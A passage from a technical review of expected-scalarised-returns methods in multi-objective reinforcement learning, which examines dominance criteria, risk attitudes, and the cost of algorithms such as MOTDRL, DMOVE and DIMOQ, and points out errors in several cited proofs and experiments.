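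The problem disappears if the objectives are independent, meaning that within each policy, the result on one objective carries no information about the result on the other. ESR dominance implies dominance on each objective separately, so one can pair the two policies' results on the first objective and then, independently, on the second, so that X is at least as good on both in every pair. Every user with an increasing utility function should then accept the elimination. Independence isn't necessary, since none of the vaccine pairings relies on it. It is also unlikely to hold in practice. For example, a storm that cuts a town's solar output may also force it to burn more gas, making both supply and emissions worse.

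The pairing test rarely eliminates anything when distributions come from noisy data. Light chose two groups of sellers on an online marketplace so that one had a much better record of fulfilling orders. That group later had the better average on every service measure, but it failed the test because it did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one carrier-transit measure. Light's proposed relaxation lets gains on some measures make up for small losses on others. It eliminates more options because its results need not hold for some users. ESR dominance also leaves out some users, but Light makes the restriction explicit and lets the analyst set its size.

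### The distributional undominated set

In 2023 Hayes helped correct the theory. He, Röpke and colleagues wrote that the ESR set "implicitly assumes" that the objectives are independent. Their appendix has a counterexample like A and B. The first policy returns (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3. The second returns (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4) with equal probability. The first dominates by joint CDF, but a user whose utility is a smoothed version of the product x₁x₂ gets an expected utility of about 8.55 from the first and 9.74 from the second.

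The same pair also refutes the strict inequality in the 2021 paper's Theorem 4 for users who *do* meet Richard's condition. Someone who adds up the two objectives gets 6 from either policy, so this user loses nothing when the ESR set drops the second one.

Röpke and colleagues replaced ESR dominance with distributional dominance. X distributionally dominates Y if

- F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and
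- on at least one objective taken alone, X's CDF is never higher than Y's and is lower somewhere.

The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains every policy that no other policy dominates in this sense. A no longer eliminates B, because the two match on each objective. The new test also never removes a policy on the Pareto front, because a dominating policy must have a higher average on at least one objective and a lower average on none. The ESR set can exclude policies on the Pareto front. A and B are both on it because they have the same average, but the ESR set drops B.

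Theorem 3.1 states that if X has a higher expected utility than Y for every strictly increasing utility function, then X distributionally dominates Y. The DUS therefore never keeps a policy when all users with such utility functions would prefer the same alternative. Theorem 3.2 gives a partial converse for two objectives. If X distributionally dominates Y, then X has a strictly higher expected utility for every strictly increasing utility function u whose cross-derivative is at most zero. The strict gap on one objective makes one of the single integrals in the earlier formula positive, which the proof of Theorem 4 lacked.

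The original limit still applies to all other users. If A is changed slightly to return (1.1, 0) or (0, 1.1), it beats B on each objective taken alone, and its joint CDF is still nowhere higher than B's. A then distributionally dominates B, so B is dropped from the DUS. But the user with u = x₁x₂ + 0.1(x₁ + x₂) gets an expected utility of 0.11 from the new A and 0.6 from B.

Röpke and colleagues use such people to argue for the DUS. Their patient who balances efficacy against comfort multiplies the two, and a case study in the appendix adds a user who values only the lower of the two objectives. Neither meets the condition in Theorem 3.2. Both still gain from the DUS in the case study. Its best policy gives the first user 49.59, against 34.87 from the best policy on the Pareto front, and gives the second 6.49, against 5.37. But no theorem rules out that the algorithm had already discarded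 an even better policy for them.

The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) is a smaller set that drops any policy distributionally dominated by a random mixture of other policies. Suppose there are three policies: one always returns (1, 5), one always returns (5, 1), and the third returns (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. A coin toss between the first two beats the third for every user with an increasing utility function, so each user must prefer one of those two to the third, and the CDUS drops it. The Pareto front keeps the third policy because neither (1, 5) nor (5, 1) is at least as good as its average of (2, 2) on both objectives. An SER user whose utility is the lower of the two objectives would choose the third policy, since it scores 2 and the others score 1. The CDUS is therefore meant for ESR users only, and in general its guarantee requires the same condition on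 the cross-derivative as Theorem 3.2.

A 2026 overview of solution concepts for ESR by Rodriguez-Soto omits the condition again. It states that if one policy's returns stochastically dominate another's, "any user" with a strictly increasing utility function would prefer it, and credits the proof to Röpke and colleagues. Röpke and colleagues proved this only for multivariate risk-averse users, and their appendix disproves the general claim. The overview also has the same confusion as between Definitions 9 and 10, since its formula compares joint CDFs but its explanation describes a higher chance of getting more on *all* objectives, which is the survival-function version.

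### Three kinds of caution

"Multivariate risk aversion" is an unfortunate name, because a person can have it and love gambling. Ordinary risk aversion concerns spread within one objective. A risk-averse user prefers a certain 2 to an even chance of 0 or 4, and the utility function curves downwards. Richard's condition concerns whether bad results on different objectives coincide. The two attitudes can occur in almost any combination:

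| Utility function | Spread within one objective | Cross-derivative | Covered by Theorem 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | Likes it | Zero | Yes |
| √x₁ + √x₂ | Dislikes it | Zero | Yes |
| √(x₁ + x₂) | Dislikes it | Negative | Yes |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | Likes it | Positive | No |
| √x₁ × √x₂ | Dislikes it | Positive | No |

The function in the top row belongs to the user who preferred the gamble L2 to the steadier L1. A user's attitude to risk comes from the utility function u, not from ESR. With u = √x₁ + √x₂, the same calculation gives about 3.44 for L1 and 2.92 for L2, so a cautious user picks L1. Switching an agent from SER to ESR therefore won't make it behave more safely if its utility function rewards long shots.

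First-order dominance doesn't favour caution either. Hayes remarks in both the 2021 paper and the thesis that stochastic dominance can determine the "most risk averse decision", but this is wrong for first-order dominance. For example, neither a certain 2 nor an even chance of 0 or 4 dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to end at or below 1 and also more likely to exceed 3. An algorithm keeps both and leaves the choice to the user. First-order dominance eliminates an option only when cautious and bold users agree that another is better. The version with joint CDFs does favour caution, but only about objectives failing together.

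Second-order dominance comes closer to what the remark describes. It compares the areas under the two CDFs up to each level k:

∫ F_X(z) dz ≤ ∫ F_Y(z) dz, with both integrals running up to k, for every k.

The certain 2 passes this test against the gamble. Up to k = 2, for instance, the area is 0 for the certain option and 1 for the gamble. Every user who is risk averse in the ordinary sense will therefore take the certain 2. In the thesis, Hayes states that second-order dominance gives at least as high an expected utility but leaves out the restriction to risk-averse users. The restriction is needed because someone with u = x² gets an expected utility of 4 from the certain option and 8 from the gamble.

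It is less clear how to define second-order dominance for several objectives. *Multivariate Majorization in Principal-Agents Models* reported in 2023 that the literature had no definition and proposed one. Light treats it as the order on which all users with increasing, concave utility functions agree. An agent designed for cautious users could discard more policies with such a test, but it might discard the policy that a risk-seeking user would prefer.

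### Letting the user choose how much risk to take

In a later paper, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale, Hayes and colleagues argue that risk-aware agents already have a utility function in effect, because someone had to decide which features of the return distribution matter. Usually a developer makes that decision before training and gets one policy. They propose learning policies for a range of attitudes to risk and letting the user choose among them afterwards.

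One of their examples is a mining company that could put most of its workforce into exploratory digging. It might find a great deal or fail to deliver what it has promised to customers. The utility is the value of what the company mines, minus a contract penalty and an amount h for damage to its reputation if it falls short. Nobody knows h, so the agent learns a policy for each of several values, and the managers compare the policies. This is ESR with an adjustable utility function. A larger h makes the exploratory digging less attractive.

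Their other example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst half or the worst 5 per cent. Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating it as a utility function whose parameter is the share of outcomes to count. It isn't a utility function in the ESR sense, because no function of a single return reproduces CVaR. Under ESR, a user who is indifferent between two policies is also indifferent to tossing a coin between them, but a user who goes by CVaR may not be. Suppose one policy always returns 1, and another returns 0 in two runs out of eight and 2 in the other six. The worst half averages 1 for both. If a coin toss before each run decides which policy to use, eight typical runs give one 0, four 1s and three 2s, and the worst half averages 0.75. With a single objective, though, a user who goes by CVaR can still safely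 discard policies that are first-order dominated, because a dominated policy is no better at any percentile.

ESR dominance is not safe for the satisficing agents that Vamplew and colleagues also discuss. Some safety researchers worry that an agent which maximises its reward without limit will cause side effects. With a single objective, Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility that falls once the return R passes a target ω, such as u = −|ω − R|. This function isn't increasing, so the guarantees behind first-order dominance and ESR dominance don't apply. If the target is 10, a policy that always returns 10 has the highest possible utility, but both tests would discard it in favour of one that always returns 12.

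## Can an agent compute the policies that ESR calls for?

The lottery and vaccine examples were short lists of options with fixed probabilities. In most problems, the agent must choose a sequence of actions and learn from experience what each sequence can lead to. How hard this is under ESR depends mainly on whether the agent knows the user's utility function.

### When past rewards change the best action

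The Bellman equation defines the value of a state s, the agent's current situation, as the highest expected total reward from there on:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + V(s′)],

where a is an action, r is the reward that follows and s′ is the next state. The agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option.

With a nonlinear utility function, this is no longer true. Rodriguez-Soto gives a small example with u = x₁² + x₂², the function from the two lotteries. The agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). If it looks only ahead, (0, 6) wins by 36 to 32. But the total returns are (1, 6) and (5, 4), with utilities of 37 and 41, so it should take (4, 4). In general, if R⁻ is the reward so far and R⁺ is the reward still to come,

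max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)].

The remedy is to make R⁻ part of the state. The value of a state is then

V(s, R⁻) = maxₐ E[V(s′, R⁻ + r)],

and at the end of the run it is u(R⁻). This is an ordinary Bellman equation again, but with many more states. The cook has only two places to be, the river and the woods, but after ten steps he could hold any of up to 66 combinations of fish and wood. If later rewards count for less, the state must also include the time.

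Roijers and colleagues tested two changes separately: learning from the utility of the total return, and letting the policy depend on the rewards so far. In their version of the cook's problem, each attempt at fishing succeeds with probability 0.1 and each attempt at gathering wood with probability 0.9. Policies that could depend on the catch so far did much better than those that couldn't. In a random problem with 100 states and four objectives, letting the policy depend on past rewards made little difference, but learning from the utility of the total return, instead of the future return alone, was essential.

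The same remedy does not work for SER when chance affects which states the agent reaches. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues explain why in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025). SER averages over every path before applying u, so the best action on one path depends on what the policy would do on all the others. Under ESR, each path contributes its own utility, so ESR is easier to optimise step by step once u is known, even though researchers have neglected it.

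### Is a single number enough?

The enlarged state also matters for a dispute about whether rewards need to be vectors. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver and co-authors, argued that maximising a scalar (single-number) reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), by Vamplew, Hayes and co-authors, replied that scalar rewards can't account for some aspects of intelligence, and that building general AI on them would risk unsafe or unethical behaviour.

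For an ESR user with a known utility function, a scalar reward is enough in principle. The designer can give the agent no reward during the run and u(R) at the end. The designer can also give a reward of u(R⁻ + r) − u(R⁻) at each step, since these rewards add up to u(R) − u(0). A cook who has a fish and one piece of wood would then get a point for picking up the second piece. The agent still has to keep track of each objective, but in the state instead of the reward. Applying u to each reward separately would fail, as Roijers and colleagues point out, because a fish without wood has a utility of 0.

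Vamplew, Hayes and co-authors have a stronger case under SER. The cook's coin toss then scores 2, while fishing all day or gathering wood all day scores 0. No scalar reward can reproduce this ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two options' rewards and cannot exceed both. So when u is known, the claim that scalar reward is not enough holds for SER but not for ESR, the criterion Hayes recommends.

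The case for vectors under ESR therefore rests mainly on users whose preferences are unknown or may change. Silver and co-authors had treated problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising reward. Vamplew, Hayes and co-authors reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They add that an agent which has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while an agent trained on one combined number may have to learn again. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the agent can learn enough about the alternatives in advance, which takes a lot of computation.

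### Searching for one good policy

Hayes's distributional Monte Carlo tree search finds a policy for a known utility function u by simulation. It builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes, plays simulated runs to the end, and applies u to the total return, including the rewards already collected. For each action, it keeps many estimates of the expected utility and updates each one with a random selection of the runs. To choose an action, it draws one of these estimates at random for each action and takes the action with the highest. The estimates for rarely tried actions vary widely, so the search still tries those actions now and then.

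Hayes and colleagues reported in 2021 that the tree search achieved state-of-the-art performance under ESR. However, it can't produce the ESR set, because its estimates measure the agent's uncertainty about an average but not how much the returns themselves vary.

### When a best policy exists

A best policy exists for any utility function u if every run ends after a fixed number of steps and there are finitely many states, actions and rewards. There are then finitely many ways to assign an action to each possible history, so one of them must have the highest expected utility.

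When runs are endless, there may be no best policy. In an example by Rodriguez-Soto, the agent can take (1, 0) or (0, 1000) at each step, and rewards lose nine-tenths of their value with every step. The utility is x + y if both objectives are positive and −1/(x + y) otherwise. An agent that takes (1, 0) once and (0, 1000) at every other step gets a utility of 112.1 if it takes (1, 0) first, 1,011.2 if it takes it second and 1,101.1 if it takes it third. Delaying (1, 0) by another step always raises the utility, but if the agent never takes it, the utility is just below zero. No policy is best because the utility function drops abruptly when the first objective reaches zero.

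For continuous utility functions, which have no jumps, Rodriguez-Soto states that some stationary policy is optimal. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state. The result depends on an unproved assumption that stationary policies can produce every return that other policies can, and it can fail even when that assumption holds. Suppose that an agent with only one state can take (1, 0) or (0, 1) at each step, that rewards halve in value with every step, and that u = x₁x₂. Taking (1, 0) first and (0, 1) at every later step returns (1, 1), which has a utility of 1. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every step and has an expected utility of only 2/3. The assumption holds here because the coin tosses can produce any sequence of actions, but they don't reliably produce one that returns (1, 1).

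A best policy exists for every continuous u if the policy may depend on the history and there are finitely many states, actions and rewards. Choices far in the future then have almost no effect on the return, so expected utility varies continuously with the policy. Since the set of policies is compact, expected utility reaches a maximum. Rodriguez-Soto expects that algorithms for ESR will have to consider non-stationary policies.

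### Learning the ESR set from samples

When the utility function is unknown, the agent has to estimate whole return distributions and decide which policies to discard. Hayes and colleagues designed an algorithm for the simplest case, a multi-armed bandit, in which each run consists of one choice from a fixed list. They call it multi-objective tabular distributional reinforcement learning (MOTDRL). It works as follows:

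1. Try every option a few times (five in the experiments).
2. For each option, keep a table with a cell for every possible return vector, and count how often each vector occurs. Dividing the counts by the number of tries gives the estimated return distribution, and adding up cells gives the joint CDF.
3. Give each option an exploration bonus of √(2 ln(n(D|E*|)^¼) / N), where n is the total number of tries, N is the number of tries of this option, D is the number of objectives and |E*| is the size of the true ESR set.
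4. Find the options that no other option ESR-dominates, try one of them at random, update its table and return to step 3.

The bonus protects options that have had too few tries for a fair comparison, and it shrinks as N grows. Hayes and colleagues write that they add it to the estimated probabilities. This would raise the joint CDF and make rarely tried options look worse. Their pseudocode instead adds it to the return, which has the intended effect.

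The formula also requires the size of the set that the algorithm is supposed to find. Hayes and colleagues supplied the correct value, 2, in both experiments. This does little harm, because using 5, the total number of options, would increase the bonus by only about 3 per cent after the first 25 tries and 1 per cent after 100,000.

They tested MOTDRL on the five abstract options and on the five vaccines, with two objectives and 10 runs in each case. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of returned options that belong in the ESR set with the share of the ESR set that the algorithm found. An option counts as correct only if its estimated joint CDF is within 0.01 of a true one at every point. MOTDRL reached a perfect score of 1 after 100,000 episodes on the abstract options and 120,000 on the vaccines.

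Hayes and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with any other method, even a very simple one. An algorithm that tried the five abstract options in turn would have 20,000 samples of each after 100,000 episodes. By a standard approximation, there would then be about a 94 per cent chance that all ten runs scored perfectly. The experiment therefore confirms that estimated distributions and ESR dominance can recover the right set, but not that the exploration bonus saves any effort. The method also needs a simulator or a very large set of records, because no doctor could give 120,000 trial vaccinations to advise one patient.

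### From single choices to sequences

Neither test involved a sequence of actions. In the thesis, Hayes extends the approach to sequences with distributional value iteration, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. It keeps a set of return distributions for each state instead of a single value. For each action, it combines the immediate reward with the distributions available from the next states, weighted by the probability of reaching each state. It then discards the ESR-dominated distributions. This produces an ESR set for a sequential problem, which MOTDRL can't do.

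Working backwards fails for a single nonlinear utility function, but it succeeds here because adding the same past reward to two distributions shifts both equally. If one distribution's joint CDF is nowhere above the other's before the shift, the same is true afterwards. An algorithm can therefore discard the worse distribution before it knows what rewards the agent will have collected. In the example with (0, 6) and (4, 4), neither dominates the other, so the algorithm keeps both.

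Problems with several agents have even more policies to compare. In *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022) study wind farms in which each turbine can face one of five directions. Ten turbines have about 9.8 million combinations of directions. The objectives are to produce more power and reduce turbulence, which wears out the machinery. A turbine's wake affects only a few of the turbines behind it, so an algorithm doesn't have to consider all the combinations at once.

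Their algorithm, distributional multi-objective variable elimination (DMOVE), processes one turbine at a time. It computes the return distributions that the turbine's five possible directions can produce for every combination of its neighbours' directions, discards the dominated ones and passes the rest on. After the last turbine, DMOVE has a set of policies for the whole farm. Because power and turbulence vary continuously, it uses neural networks rather than a table with fixed cells to learn their distributions.

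DMOVE computed ESR sets for simulated farms with 4, 8, 9 and 10 turbines. Hayes and colleagues did not compare it with another method, and they left an analysis of how much computation it needs to future work. The method learns a separate distribution for each group of turbines and adds them up, which treats the groups' random variation as independent, although one gust can affect several groups in a real wind farm.

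Hayes and colleagues plotted the averages because the sets were too large to show the distribution for every policy. An operator choosing from one of these sets would face the same difficulty.

### What the larger sets cost

Röpke and colleagues measured how much computation this takes in 2023. Their algorithm, distributional multi-objective Q-learning (DIMOQ), learns the DUS, the successor to the ESR set, without being given the rules of the environment. It first uses 50,000 random walks to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. It then builds sets of return distributions over 2,000 training episodes, discarding dominated distributions. They ran it on five random problems of each size, all with two objectives.

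| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum steps per run | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean runtime | 81 seconds | 1 hour 49 minutes | 17 hours |
| Mean number of policies in the DUS | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Share of the DUS also in the CDUS | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| Share of the DUS also on the Pareto front | 40% | 6.3% | 3.4% |

The runtime rose by a factor of about 750, and even the large problems are tiny by the standards of reinforcement learning. Each experiment used a single processor core, so better hardware would help, but it wouldn't change how quickly the runtime grows. A user would also have to choose among hundreds of policies, compared with about twenty on the Pareto front. Röpke and colleagues expect real problems to have more structure than random ones, which may make them easier.

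Even to reach these runtimes, DIMOQ has to round distributions to three decimals and merge similar ones when an intermediate set exceeds 10, 15 or 20 distributions, depending on the size of the problem. The sets in the table are therefore approximations, and merging could remove a policy that some user needs.

DIMOQ also leaves out some useful policies because, for each next state, it uses the same continuation whatever reward the agent has just received. This does no harm if a given move always brings the same reward. But suppose a cook goes fishing and is still at the river afterwards, whether or not he caught anything. DIMOQ could not learn a policy of leaving once he has two fish unless the state included his catch, which would multiply the number of states.

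### Neural networks and lists of possible users

Newer methods scale better when the designer knows something about the user's preferences. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict the joint return distribution for each action. The agent adds the rewards so far to every predicted return, applies u to each sum and averages the results, as ESR requires. On two standard test problems, it learned better policies than earlier ESR methods with half as many steps of experience.

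A second version learns policies for a list of utility functions at once. Each function has its own learner, and all the learners use the same experience. Chouaki and colleagues tried it with five functions, including the product of two objectives and the lower of the two. It had 500,000 steps in total across the five functions, while the version that learns one policy at a time had 500,000 for each. The shared version matched or beat every alternative on three functions and came last on the other two.

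This works when the designer knows the general form of the user's preferences but not the exact numbers, as with the mining company's unknown damage to its reputation, but not when the user's utility function is missing from the list. Cai and co-authors (2023) generate a varied list automatically and train a policy for each function, but Chouaki and colleagues note that approximating the full set well requires many rounds of training. Chouaki and colleagues also cite distributional value iteration and DIMOQ, which learn a set without such a list but are limited to discrete states and actions.

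Adding objectives is a problem even with neural networks, because the number of cells in the predicted distribution grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 50 levels per objective, each action needs 2,500 cells for two objectives, 125,000 for three and 15.6 billion for six. One of the test problems, a tree in which the agent chooses left or right seven times to reach a fruit, normally has six objectives, but Chouaki and colleagues used at most three.
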